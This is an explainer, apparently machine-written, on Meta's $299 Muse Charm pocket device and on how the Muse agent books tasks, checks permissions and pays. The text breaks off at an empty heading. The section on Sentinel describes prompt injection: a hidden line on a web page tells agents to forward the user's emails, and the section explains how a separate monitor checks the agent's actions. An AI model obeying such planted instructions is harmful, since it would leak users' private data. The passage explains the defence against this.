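# Meta's Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device for an AI agent

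## What the Muse Charm is and how its price became known

The Muse Charm is a pocket-sized device from Meta. Its only purpose is to let people talk to Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, without taking out a phone and opening an app. Meta began taking orders for it in the United States on 1 December 2026. It costs $299, including 12 months of mobile service on Verizon.

Journalists describe the device in different ways. MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026) calls it a wearable. Telecompaper's *Meta launches Muse Charm AI dongle in US with Verizon* calls it a dongle and describes a small, rounded square that fits in a pocket or on a chain. Engadget's *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* (Bell, 2026) compares it to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped virtual pet of the 1990s. The resemblance is closer in looks than in function, because the Charm connects to a service that runs elsewhere,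 while a Tamagotchi was a complete toy.

### An agent rather than a chatbot

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks in other services, such as booking or buying. Someone who asks a chatbot about flights to Rome gets advice or a list of fares, and then has to open the airline's site, pick a flight and type in a card number. An agent can take those steps for them. One of Meta's advertising pictures for the Charm shows a price update on its screen, with an offer to book a cheaper flight to Rome.

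Besides a good language model, this takes access to the outside accounts where the task happens and the ability to keep working while the user does something else. Meta advertises that Muse can do research, track prices and sort out schedules in the background, then report the results. Meta also claims that it can send email, book travel and fill out forms, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Plans $300 Price for Muse Charm AI Device, The Information Reports* (2026).

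Chatbots and agents overlap, since many chatbots now search the web or open files on request. For a buyer of the Charm, the practical difference is that an agent can change things outside the conversation, for example by sending an email or spending the user's money. Meta requires the user to approve purchases first.

An agent can also act only where other companies allow it. *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain* (Fried, 2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair among the retailers that had newly signed up to work with Muse by late September. Amazon had decided not to allow it. A Charm owner who shops mostly at Amazon therefore gets a less capable agent than one who shops at Walmart.

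### The hardware

The front of the Charm is mostly a touchscreen of roughly 2 inches (5 cm). It is an OLED display, in which each pixel gives off its own light. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), the screen mainly shows the Muse mascot, a character whose name, look and voice the owner can choose. It also has room for short messages. Meta's pictures include a rainy weekend forecast with a suggestion to find something to do indoors, notes from a meeting in progress, and a reminder to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake. The screen is big enough for a glance at an answer but would be too small for comparing hotels comfortably. Owners control the device mainly by voice.

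The owner presses a button on the side to wake the agent, then asks a question or gives it a task. They talk through the device's microphones and speakers. The microphones also record meetings, which Muse turns into notes. Meta evidently expects people to want this, because the title of its product page calls the Charm a notetaker as well as an agent.

The Charm has one camera on the front and one on the back. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced the device, he said the cameras let owners show Muse what is going on around them. Meta announced live video chat with Muse at the same event. Presumably the rear camera is for showing the surroundings and the front one is for video chat.

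The Charm's fingerprint sensor checks that the person holding it is its owner. This matters more than on most gadgets of its size because Muse can spend money and the Charm is easy to lose. Meta sells cases and straps that attach it to a bag or keys, which also keeps the button within reach.

The casing is rated IP54, which means it keeps out harmful amounts of dust and withstands splashes from any direction. According to TechSpot, the Charm should survive light rain and spilled drinks but not a fall into a sink. Meta says the battery lasts up to 24 hours on one charge, but an owner who talks to Muse all day over the mobile network will probably get less.

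The Charm has Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and 5G. Muse runs on a computer in the cloud, so the Charm would be of little use without a connection. The 5G radio lets owners use it away from Wi-Fi without carrying a phone.

Setting up the Charm requires an iPhone or Android phone with the Muse app. GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026) says two apps are needed. After setup, the Charm can connect over Wi-Fi or through Verizon without the phone.

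### From Muse's launch to the shops

Meta launched Muse itself only three months ago, on 8 September 2026, and it caught on quickly enough to unsettle the stock market. About two weeks after the launch, Fried described a sell-off by investors who feared that agents would weaken brands' hold on their customers.

Zuckerberg showed the Charm to the public on 23 September at Meta Connect, the company's yearly conference. He said it would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" for anyone not wearing Meta's smart glasses. Meta promised to put it on sale by December, and Reuters reported at the time that the company expected to ship it that month.

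Meta did not announce a price for the Charm, though it priced other hardware the same day. Its first audio-only glasses would start at $349, and a slimmer virtual-reality headset, due the following spring, would cost $1,299. The Charm's price turned out to be $299, $50 less than the cheapest of the new audio glasses.

On 19 November, eight weeks after Zuckerberg's demonstration, the technology news site The Information published the first reported price, saying that Meta planned to charge $300. Meta opened orders through the Muse app on 1 December, just under ten weeks after the demonstration, which met its schedule if "by December" includes the first of the month. The Charm reached the company's own shops on 3 December. Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), the formal announcement, came out the same day.

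### The November report

The technology site Engadget reported the price in *Meta's Muse Charm will reportedly cost $300* (Campbell, 2026). The full headline also mentioned free Verizon 5G, but the line beneath it said only that the device "might" come with a free data plan. The word "reportedly" and the timing both indicate that the news was second-hand. EconoTimes had published the same terms more than two hours earlier, crediting The Information. A Reuters story, which Deccan Chronicle ran in India the next day as *Meta To Price Muse Charm AI Gadget At $300* (2026), also gave these terms and credited The Information.

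The reports trace back to The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business*, which attributes the plan in its opening sentence to "a person familiar with the matter". This stock phrase in business journalism means that the reporter knows who the source is. Readers can't tell from it whether the source works for Meta, Verizon or a supplier, or what they stood to gain by talking.

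Meta spokesperson Tyler Yee told The Information that the company was "charmed by the interest in our AI devices" and would have more to share soon, but neither confirmed nor denied the price. Verizon did not immediately respond to Reuters.

On 19 November, the only source for the story was one unnamed person. The outlets that carried it were all repeating the same claim, so their number did not make it more reliable. There was still some reason to think the claim was likely. It was specific, it named the carrier, and it concerned a product that Meta had already promised for the following month. Companies have normally set a price that close to release. But as EconoTimes correctly pointed out, neither Meta nor Verizon had publicly confirmed the terms.

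Reuters wrote that Meta would offer "up to" 12 months of free data, so some buyers might get less. Deccan Chronicle's headline dropped the "up to" from the 12 months, and Engadget's headline gave no length. Someone who read only those headlines would have been surer of the offer than the reporting justified.

Twelve days later, Meta's own terms made it possible to check the main claims. The reported price of $300 was off by only a dollar, and the report was also right about free data. Meta includes 12 months of Verizon service at no charge, subject to conditions, which is slightly more generous than the cautious version of the report had suggested.

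The Information also wrote that Meta would offer "user subsidies", a claim that is harder to check. It was correct if the subsidy was the free year of service, but a bulletin from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, *Meta拟推出Muse Charm，定价为300美元* ("Meta plans to launch Muse Charm, priced at $300"), lists the subsidies and the free 5G as separate plans. A separate subsidy would suggest something like a discount on the device, but the launch coverage mentions none, and TechSpot, MacRumors and Bell all give the price as $299. Most likely, the free service was the subsidy and the bulletin split one plan into two. Meta may also have considered a discount and dropped it, or may be keeping one for later.

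The report also covered Meta's motives, which a price list cannot confirm. 钛媒体 describes the free 5G as a way to make Muse respond faster, while Meta advertises it as a way for owners to leave their phones behind. Both could be true. The Information also presented the Charm as a bet that a small gadget would boost Meta's hardware business and bring new users to Muse. After a few days of sales, it is too early to tell whether it is doing either.

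On the same day, 东方财富网's *Meta已将其智能手表的大范围发布推迟至2027年* (2026), a one-sentence newswire flash from the Chinese financial portal also known as Eastmoney, said that Meta had delayed the wide release of its smartwatch until 2027 and aimed to sell 10 million wearable devices in the second half of 2026. The flash cites no source. It appeared in the early hours of 20 November in China, when it was still the afternoon of 19 November in New York, so it may well derive from The Information's article, though that is a guess from the timing.

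The watch claim has held up less well than the price. Two weeks later, *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* (Levytam, 2026) described Meta as exploring watches and larger handheld devices for Muse without committing to a 2027 launch. Readers of the November stories had good reason to trust the $300 price more than the watch date, because a price is mostly fixed two weeks before a product ships, while plans for a product a year or more away can still change.

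### Who can buy one

The Charm is for sale to adults in the United States. For the first two days, buyers could get one only by asking Muse in its phone app, and the agent placed the order inside the chat. Meanwhile, Meta's product page showed the price next to a "Notify me" button.

Taking orders through Muse was a good demonstration of what an agent does, but it limited the first customers to people who already used Muse and owned a phone that could run it. Even someone hoping to avoid smartphones altogether needed one to place an order. Since 3 December, buyers have also been able to get a Charm without asking an agent, at Meta's own shops, called Meta Lab stores, though they still need a phone to set it up.

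## How the Muse agent carries out a request

Suppose a Charm owner presses the button and says "book me a haircut on Thursday". The request doesn't specify the salon, time or price, so Muse has to work those out. It also has to find a free slot, access the salon's booking system and commit the user to the appointment, perhaps with a deposit. Almost all of this work happens in Meta's data centers.

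Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes the middle of the process: the cloud computer where the agent works, the check on its actions, the user's approval and the payment. It came out before the Charm went on sale and does not explain how speech gets from a device to the agent. The account of that step here is largely inference from the hardware and from how other voice assistants work.

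### From the button to the data center

The fingerprint check comes first. It probably happens on the device, as on phones, because that avoids sending the fingerprint over the network. The owner then speaks, and the Charm sends the audio to Meta.

At the other end, a voice model presumably starts interpreting the speech while the owner is still talking. The request then goes to the model that plans the work. One model could do both jobs, but the specifications of Muse Wonder, a language model that Meta released in October, suggest that they are at least partly divided. Kanchwala reports in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* that Wonder accepts audio, text, images, video and PDFs but produces only text. If Wonder handles the haircut request, some other system has to read the answer aloud in the owner's chosen voice.

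The Charm handles the button, fingerprint, sound, screen and radio. The planning model, the browser and the user's saved data are in the cloud. A model that can plan a multi-step errand needs far more memory and electricity than a device this small can provide.

The Charm connects to the cloud over Wi-Fi when it can and otherwise tries Verizon's network, according to GeekRadar, which cites Meta's help pages. If neither works, it can connect over Bluetooth through the owner's phone, as long as the phone is nearby and online.

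A weak signal matters most at the start and end of a request, when the device sends the owner's words to the data center and receives the answer. Any delay in either step leaves a silence in the conversation. Heavy users may notice such delays even in good coverage, because Meta warns that Verizon speeds may fall after a monthly data threshold, which its published terms don't specify.

The work in between should not depend on the Charm's signal, because Muse loads the salon's website in a browser that runs in the data center. Meta says that Muse keeps working after people close the app, and the same is presumably true when a Charm loses its connection. But if Muse needs the owner's consent to book the last free slot on Thursday, another customer may take it while the Charm is out of coverage.

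### The models that do the planning

Meta uses the name Muse for several products. The name alone refers to the agent, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder are language models, and Muse Code is a separate product for programmers. The agent is a language model plus the software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model tools such as a browser and returns the results to it.

When the agent launched in September, it ran on Muse Spark, which Meta had introduced in April. Meta had released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, six days before the agent, so the agent most likely launched with that version. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the update was significantly better at coding and at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called the update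 "very competitive with frontier models".

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. The company said Wonder would soon power more of the Muse app, starting with subscribers, and that it would later build specialized models from Wonder for all users. Two Charm owners who make the same request may therefore get different models, depending on whether they pay.

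Kanchwala reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gave Wonder 52 points and Wonder Full 56 on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kanchwala also cites SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, on which Wonder Full scored 57.5, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Both rivals beat Wonder Full on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another agentic benchmark.

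These results put Meta's models close to the best competing models in October, but they are only loosely related to tasks like booking a haircut. Meta offers Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers, so the coding scores are for a model that Charm owners don't get. Booking an appointment depends more on reading a cluttered web page correctly and choosing the right date, which coding tests measure indirectly at best.

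Muse comes up with its own plan for a request and carries it out once the user authorizes it, according to the technology site Android Authority. For the haircut, a sensible plan would be to look up the user's regular salon, check the calendar for free hours on Thursday, open the salon's booking page, pick a slot that fits and ask the user to confirm it. If Muse has no record of a regular salon, it should ask which one to use.

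Plans like this often fail partway, for example because the salon closes on Thursdays or its booking page won't load. Meta says Wonder has a trait called Active Focus, meaning it tries other approaches when stuck, recovers from errors and checks in before important actions. Here, it might look for the salon on another booking site or offer the user a choice of Friday slots.

### A separate computer for each user

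Muse carries out the plan on the Muse Secure VM (virtual machine), a computer that exists in software. Many virtual machines can share the same hardware while staying separate. According to *What is Meta Muse?*, an explainer from the software vendor eesel AI, each user's machine runs Linux and has its own browser, storage and memory. Meta says that no other user's agent can reach it.

The language model seems to run outside the VM, since eesel AI describes data leaving the VM for inference, the step in which a model processes its input and produces an output. Presumably, the VM sends the model what is on the booking page, the model returns an instruction such as clicking on Thursday, and the VM clicks and sends back the new page. A single booking could take dozens of these rounds.

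The separation between users does not prevent Meta from looking inside a user's machine. Meta's policies forbid this, but a Meta executive acknowledged that it is technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Meta planned to offer a Muse Confidential VM by the end of 2026, which would encrypt everything on the machine with a key that only the user holds.

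Muse has more than one way to reach the salon. The most general is the browser, where it can open pages and fill out forms much as a person would. The user can watch it do so, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In principle this works on any website, but Amazon and some other sites turn agents away. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. A salon-booking service could adopt the same rule, and a user who sent Muse there anyway might lose their account.

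Muse can also work through connected services, which are outside accounts that the user lets it read or act in. SiliconANGLE's examples include email, calendars, finances, health and fitness, and smart-home apps. Muse can check a connected calendar to see when the user is free on Thursday, and it could use a connected email account to write to a salon that takes bookings by email.

Since November, Muse has also been able to phone businesses in the United States. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, cites a TechCrunch report that only paying subscribers get this feature and that many businesses hang up on AI callers. Some small salons take bookings only by phone, so free users may have to make the call themselves. They couldn't use the Charm to do so, because its Verizon service doesn't carry ordinary voice calls. Muse's own calls must therefore start from Meta's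 systems.

### Sentinel's check and the user's approval

Sentinel checks each action Muse proposes before it reaches the internet, and either allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Meta describes Sentinel as a second agent that runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is separate from it at the system level.

According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares each proposed action with a set of policies, which are rules about what the agent may do. The action goes ahead if a policy authorizes it; otherwise, the user gets a notification and decides whether to allow it. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi adds that Sentinel monitors network traffic and system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file.

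Sentinel checks Muse's actions separately because Muse reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. A web page, message or file may contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the salon's page contained a hidden line telling agents to forward the visitor's recent emails. If Muse followed it, Sentinel would still have to approve the forwarding. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, said that the agent can't override Sentinel. But Sentinel could still let a harmful action through if one of the user's policies allowed it.

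Opening the salon's website is low-risk, so Sentinel presumably allows it without asking the user. Submitting the booking form is more serious because it shares a name and phone number and commits the user to an appointment. Meta lists sending an email and making a purchase as examples of sensitive actions that need approval. Booking a haircut with a deposit is clearly a purchase, and although a free booking is harder to classify, a careful agent should ask for approval then too.

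The approval request has to include the details the user needs to decide, here the salon, the time and any deposit. Charm owners can presumably answer by voice or on the touchscreen. The small screen should work well enough for approving one appointment, but less well for a purchase with a page of cancellation terms.

Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. Muse therefore carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized and asks for approval only before sensitive ones.

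### What the user can permit

The most basic choice is between read access and write access. With read access to an email account, Muse can find last month's confirmation from the salon, but it needs write access to send the salon a message. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, this distinction is enforced by Sentinel, which sits between the agent and the internet. The limit on read access therefore doesn't depend only on Muse's own behavior.

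Users can also set finer limits within a service. According to Axios, a permission can apply to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. In the haircut example, these limits might work as follows:

| Kind of limit | What the user might allow |
|---|---|
| Task | Muse may check the calendar to find a time for this haircut, but not for other purposes |
| Service | Muse may add events to the calendar but may not open the email account |
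| Transaction | Muse may pay one $20 deposit to this salon |
| Period | Muse may use the calendar until Thursday evening |

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake, but Muse has to ask for access more often. A user who allows calendar access only to book one haircut will have to allow it again for the next. Giving Muse lasting access to a calendar and an email account makes it faster, but also increases the harm it could do if it misreads a request.

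New users don't have to make all of these choices in advance. According to ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), a summary of a review in Lenny's Newsletter, Muse asks for access only when a task calls for it. It then confirms what it has found and asks for approval before acting on personal data. People who bought a Charm to get away from their phones still use them to manage connected services in the Muse app.

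Users can change a permission or disconnect a service at any time. Disconnecting a service stops Muse from using the account, but it can't recall an email Muse has already sent. It also may not erase what Muse has learned from the account, since Meta describes forgetting as something the user asks for separately.

### Paying and logging in

If the salon wants a deposit, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The user first adds a payment method. Before buying something, Muse asks for approval, and Link then generates a single-use card number. Muse enters that number at checkout, and Link presumably charges the user's real card.

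With a one-time number, neither Muse nor the salon receives the real card number. If hackers later broke into the salon's website, the number they found there would be useless. A one-time number can't prevent a payment for the wrong day or the wrong salon, so the user has to catch those errors when approving the purchase.

Meta says that eligible purchases through Link also come with free coverage for lost or damaged items, price-drop protection and free returns. Most of these protections suit goods better than services, since a service such as a haircut can't be returned.

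The first Charm buyers had to order through Muse, and they similarly reviewed the order in the app before authorizing it. When Bell tried this for Engadget, the process included setting up a payment method, according to GeekRadar.

Muse handles passwords on the same principle. The user's login details go into secure storage, and Meta says that Muse can use them without seeing them, even when the user types a password directly into Muse's browser. Mathrubhumi describes surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real details. Muse would work with the token, and another part of the system would supply the actual password when the salon's website requires it.

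Hiding a password makes it harder for the agent to leak it. But once Muse has logged in to an account, it can act there even without knowing the password. The user then depends on permissions and Sentinel to keep the agent from changing or canceling other appointments.

At launch, Meta said Muse would soon support Shop Pay as a second way to pay, and the password manager 1Password, which would let Muse use logins that people have already saved there.

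### The answer and the record

When the booking is complete, Muse tells the user. On the Charm, it probably does this with a spoken sentence and a short message on the screen. If Muse has write access to the user's calendar, it can also add the appointment.

In the app, the agent's animated character holds a tiny laptop while the agent carries out a task and an orb while it creates media, according to ClawBeat's summary. The character on the Charm's screen may similarly show owners whether Muse is still working on a slower task.

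Meta promises an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. ClawBeat describes an activity feed that lists individual steps, including the tools and scripts Muse used. If the user arrives on Thursday and the salon has no booking, the feed should show whether Muse submitted the form.

### Background work, memory and suggestions

If the salon has no free slots on Thursday, Muse could watch for a cancellation in the background and notify the user when a slot opens or when it needs approval. Meta gives more ambitious examples, such as getting a better price for a used car, negotiating a lower bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. These tasks are possible because the virtual machine can keep running while the user's devices are off.

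Muse should need to ask fewer questions to book the next haircut, because it remembers things between conversations. A language model doesn't do this by itself, so the software around it has to save information and supply it again later. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a WIRED review with the same title, describes a "Memory" document in which Muse keeps the user's long-term preferences and commitments. After one booking, it might contain the salon's name and the user's preference for mornings.

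Users can edit this document but can't switch it off completely. They can also tell Muse to forget a particular fact. Wonder adds what Meta calls Active Memory, which carries relevant context from one conversation to another.

Memory also lets Muse make unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. In another, it proposes a dinner party menu that fits the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. By the same logic, it could offer to book another haircut after six weeks.

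These suggestions will get better as people give Muse access to more of their data. For example, it can't remind someone to leave for a party if it doesn't have permission to read the calendar that the party is in. The same WIRED review, as ClawBeat summarizes it, found that Muse constantly prompted users for personal information.

Meeting notes probably use the same cloud systems as spoken requests. Because the notes appear on the Charm's screen during the meeting, the audio probably goes to the data center as people speak. Poor reception in a conference room could therefore disrupt note-taking. Muse may also be able to act on the notes. For example, if someone promised to send a price quote by Friday, Muse could draft the email and ask the user to approve it.

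### Free and paid plans

Muse has a free tier and two paid ones. Meta measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. SiliconANGLE's launch report gives the weekly allowance for free users, and Owen's November article gives the weekly allowances for subscribers.

| Monthly price | Tokens per week | Phone calls to US businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 million | No |
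| $20 | 500 million | Yes |
| $100 | 3 billion | Yes |

A token is about four characters of English, so the free allowance is roughly 75 million words a week. That is more than anyone could use in conversation, but an agent uses tokens much faster because the model may have to reread the page and the task history at every step. As an illustration, if a booking took 40 steps and each step used 50,000 tokens, it would use 2 million tokens, and the free allowance would cover 50 bookings a week.

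Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions help pay for the computing that heavy users need. The allowance is generous compared with what Meta charges software developers, who pay $4 per million tokens sent to Wonder. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost $400. However, free users may well get a cheaper model, and Meta may count tokens differently in the app.

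Prices in mid-November were the same as at launch. The main change was the addition of phone calls, which gives people a reason to subscribe even if they never reach the free limit. Owen notes that TechCrunch didn't report how calls count against the token allowance. The free year that comes with the Charm covers mobile service, so an owner who wants Muse to make calls should expect to pay another $20 a month.

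The plans are easy to confuse with Meta's other subscriptions. Bell (2026), in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, reported a range called Meta One that costs $2.99 to $499 a month. Muse Code reportedly has a Power plan at $50 and a Maximum plan at $200. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* gives similar names, Power and Max, for the agent's expected plans in India, at 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month. Meta has not confirmed those prices. The second is five times the first, as in the United States.

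Meta does not appear to have published how many people use Muse. The closest figure is more than 900,000 downloads in the first week, from ClawBeat's summary of the WIRED review. That count leaves out people who use Muse only on the web or through WhatsApp, and it includes people who tried the app only once. By November, Muse had expanded to four countries, and people in India could join a waiting list.

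## Meta's case for giving the agent its own device

People can already reach Muse through a phone app, a website or WhatsApp, so Meta has to give them a reason to buy a separate device. Most of Meta's public case has come from Zuckerberg, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, chief design officer Alan Dye, and Billy Sorrentino, who runs the studio that designed the Charm.

Meta has made its case in pieces, on stage and in interviews. Zuckerberg's central claim is that the Charm is the fastest way to talk to Muse for anyone not wearing glasses. That claim matters only if speed matters, and Meta left most of its reasons unstated in the reported remarks. The steps in the argument about the time a phone takes and the distraction it causes are therefore reconstructed, while the points about voice, cameras and choice of device come more directly from Meta.

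### Why a few seconds might matter

Meta's argument starts from how people use an agent. Asking Muse to book a haircut for Thursday takes a few seconds, and Muse then works for several minutes without the user needing to watch. If most requests are like this, getting ready to make one can take as long as making it, and the delay adds up when people make many of them. The same few seconds would hardly matter to someone sitting down to a two-hour film.

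Starting a request on a phone usually means taking it out, unlocking it, and finding and opening the Muse app. Suppose this takes eight seconds longer than using the Charm. Someone who made 30 requests a day would save four minutes a day, or about 24 hours a year, but with only three requests the saving would be 24 seconds a day, which the user might not notice. The argument is therefore much stronger for heavy users. It also depends on requests that people would otherwise not bother to make, such as adding something to a shopping list while walking the dog.

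Phones also distract people with other apps and messages. A person who picks one up to book a haircut may see a message, answer it, and put the phone away without booking anything. The Charm runs only Muse, so it has no social media feed to open by accident. This argument would be awkward for Meta to press, since it owns Facebook and Instagram. The Charm could also distract people if Muse makes too many unprompted suggestions.

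Meta addresses the delay by letting owners open the agent with a single touch. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), based on an interview with Dye and Sorrentino, describes a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent. Owners also wake Muse by pressing the side button, so the sensor is probably in that button, which would let one press both identify the owner and open the agent. On a phone, these are usually separate steps.

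The time this saves depends on where people keep the device. A Charm clipped to a bag strap is quick to reach, but one at the bottom of the bag may take longer to find than a phone. Zuckerberg's claim makes most sense for people who wear the Charm or hold it.

### A connection of its own, and a voice

The Charm has its own 5G radio, so after setup it can work without a phone nearby. A device that depended on a phone would save its owner from taking the phone out, but would be useless when the phone was left at home. Siegler (2026), in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, calls the Charm Meta's first device since the 2013 Facebook phone that doesn't have to be tethered to a smartphone.

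Siegler compares the free year of service to Amazon's original Kindle e-reader, which came with free cellular access so that it would "just work" and buyers could download books without arranging a data plan. Meta removes the same obstacle for a year, which matters because people can't easily judge how useful the Charm is before buying it. Siegler still doubts the device because he thinks a Mac, iPhone or Apple Watch is better at everything the Charm does. He finds its connection and its reliance on voice more interesting than the device itself.

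Voice suits an agent better than it suits most software. On a booking site, the user has to fill in set fields. Someone speaking to an agent can say "Thursday, after ten, somewhere near the office", and the agent can turn that into a search and ask about anything missing. This is close to how people give tasks to a human assistant, and it needs very little screen. At Connect, Meta also announced real-time voice conversations with Muse, which should make such follow-up questions less stilted.

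The cameras could also let someone show the agent a broken cupboard hinge and ask for a replacement without knowing what the part is called.

Speech works less well on a quiet train or in a shared office, where other people can hear the request. It is also a slow way to receive a long answer, such as a list of 12 hotels. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are easy to describe and have a short result.

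### From a 3D-printed experiment to a product

Dye came to Meta from Apple, where he had worked since 2006 and had led software interface design since 2015. Zuckerberg phoned him and invited him to dinner, according to MacTechNews' *Interview mit Apples früherem UI-Chef* ("Interview with Apple's former UI chief"). Dye said the chance to be responsible for both hardware and software design especially appealed to him. He started on 31 December 2025.

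Some people at Apple and around it were not sorry to see Dye leave. *Alan Dye Leaving Apple for Meta* (Tsai, 2025), a collection of reactions, quotes the Apple commentator John Gruber, who called Dye's decade in charge of software design "on the whole, terrible". MacTechNews also mentions growing criticism that Dye favored looks over function. That criticism concerns his earlier work, but it is relevant here because Meta sells the device on both charm and convenience.

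Sorrentino also came from Apple, where he led teams behind the Liquid Glass redesign and visionOS, the software for Apple's headset. Before that he was a design chief at the magazine Wired. At Meta he runs the Future Design Studio, which aims to stay below 20 designers. Cool Hunting reports that they come from fields including fashion, illustration and sound design, which suit a talking character that people wear on a bag.

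Meta was used to releasing products quickly and improving them in public, and part of Sorrentino's job was to persuade it to spend more time on polish. His motto was "slow is smooth, and smooth is fast", meaning that careful work saves time because less of it has to be redone. The motto makes sense for hardware, because a software update can fix a confusing menu but not a badly placed button.

The studio's first hires arrived in February 2026. The Charm began as a 3D-printed experiment, not an assignment to build a particular product. Printing a case is a cheap way to test how a shape feels in the hand or on a keychain before engineers fit a battery and radio inside it. Sorrentino stressed that the designers depended on working closely with Meta's engineering and AI teams.

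Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, credits the device to Dye's design lab and Meta's Superintelligence group, and says it runs a new operating system made for Muse. Zuckerberg showed the device less than eight months after the first designers arrived, and Meta was taking orders within ten months of their arrival. That is fast for a device with its own cellular radio and operating system, even for a company with Meta's money.

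Muse had been public for only 15 days when Zuckerberg showed the Charm, so Meta must have settled most of the hardware before it could learn from ordinary users of the agent. The designers could have learned from their own use and from colleagues or early testers, but people who build an agent for a living probably use it more, and tolerate its faults more, than the average buyer will.

### The character and the button

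Zuckerberg called the Charm "a joyful little device", and Pero (2026) played on the phrase to criticize its price in *Meta’s ‘Joyful’ Muse Charm May Cost a Not-So-Joyful $300*. Most of the joy is supposed to come from the animated character on the screen. Meta's mascot is called Jolly, but owners can customize their own character.

Sorrentino defends this approach by saying that "every new tool is cold, until an artist warms it with intent." Many people are uneasy about an AI that can read their email and spend their money, and a friendly character may make them more willing to try it. Letting owners design the character may also make the agent feel like theirs rather than Meta's.

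Animation can also show at a glance whether Muse is listening, working or waiting for an answer. Clear poses matter more for this than a cute face, and a plain icon might work nearly as well.

Some people dislike the avatar's cuteness. In *Meta's new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, Fear (2026) describes feeling infantilized by it, and Pero suggests that Meta put "a cute little guy" on the hardware to get people to use Muse. An appealing character could also lead people to trust the agent more than its performance warrants.

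The button is a more restrained choice. Many voice assistants wait for a spoken phrase, so a microphone stays on and software keeps checking for a match. These systems sometimes mistake other speech for the phrase and start recording. The Charm's owner starts a request deliberately by pressing the button. Dye and Sorrentino told Cool Hunting that they had designed the device to earn the trust of people wary of Meta, and the button fits that aim. It probably also saves battery power, and the owner already has to touch the device for the fingerprint check.

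The owner needs a free hand to press the button. Someone kneading dough or carrying two bags of groceries can't easily do that, even though talking to an agent would be especially useful then. Meta seems to have decided that avoiding accidental recordings was worth losing some of those requests.

### "Personal superintelligence" and the glasses

At Connect, Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to grow into a "personal superintelligence" that billions of people would use to pursue their goals and improve their lives. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Zuckerberg was describing a future Muse, since the current agent still needs help with some bookings.

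Zuckerberg uses "personal" mainly to mean that each individual directs the AI toward their own ends. He set out the idea in an open letter in July 2025, contrasting it with a future in which a few organizations use superintelligence centrally to automate work. The word also implies that the AI knows its user well. In the letter, he predicted that glasses would become people's main computers because they can capture what the wearer sees and hears.

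In Zuckerberg's view, the software needs hardware because a camera and microphone let an agent work from its user's surroundings as well as from what the user remembers to type. But the Charm spends much of its time in a pocket and waits for a press, so it gives Muse far less of this context than glasses could.

Zuckerberg describes the Charm as the device for people who aren't wearing glasses, which ranks it second to them. But when he said this, Muse wasn't yet on Meta's AI glasses. Fried reports that the company promised it only "in the coming months", which gave the Charm a head start.

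Bosworth gives a different reason for having both. *Meta says Muse could expand to watches, home devices* (Horne, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg podcast interview in which he described a "constellation" of devices that all reach the same agent. Glasses remain a major focus, but he expects some people to prefer something they can hold or wear on the wrist. He also said many people at Meta had loaded Muse onto their old Portals, the video-calling displays the company no longer sells.

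Dye made a similar point in the same interview, explaining that a product might suit one person and not another. "We're not trying to create the singular icon," he said (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Won't Rule Out a Phone-Like Device for Muse*). This is a much more modest claim than Zuckerberg's forecast of billions of users, which is for Muse. The Charm needs to appeal to only some of those users.

Meta's case is modest, so it is easier to defend but harder to test. If the Charm sells badly, Meta can say the device was right for fewer people than expected and move on to the next one. Siegler argues that it doesn't really matter whether the Charm is a hit, because Meta's larger aim is to depend less on phone makers.

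According to Bosworth, Meta has developed more than one smartwatch in the past, but it had trouble finding a good reason for customers to choose its watch instead of a competitor's. He believes Muse now provides that reason. Buyers can reasonably expect a reason to choose the Charm too, but Muse alone is a weaker one, because they can use Muse without the device.

### What Meta could measure

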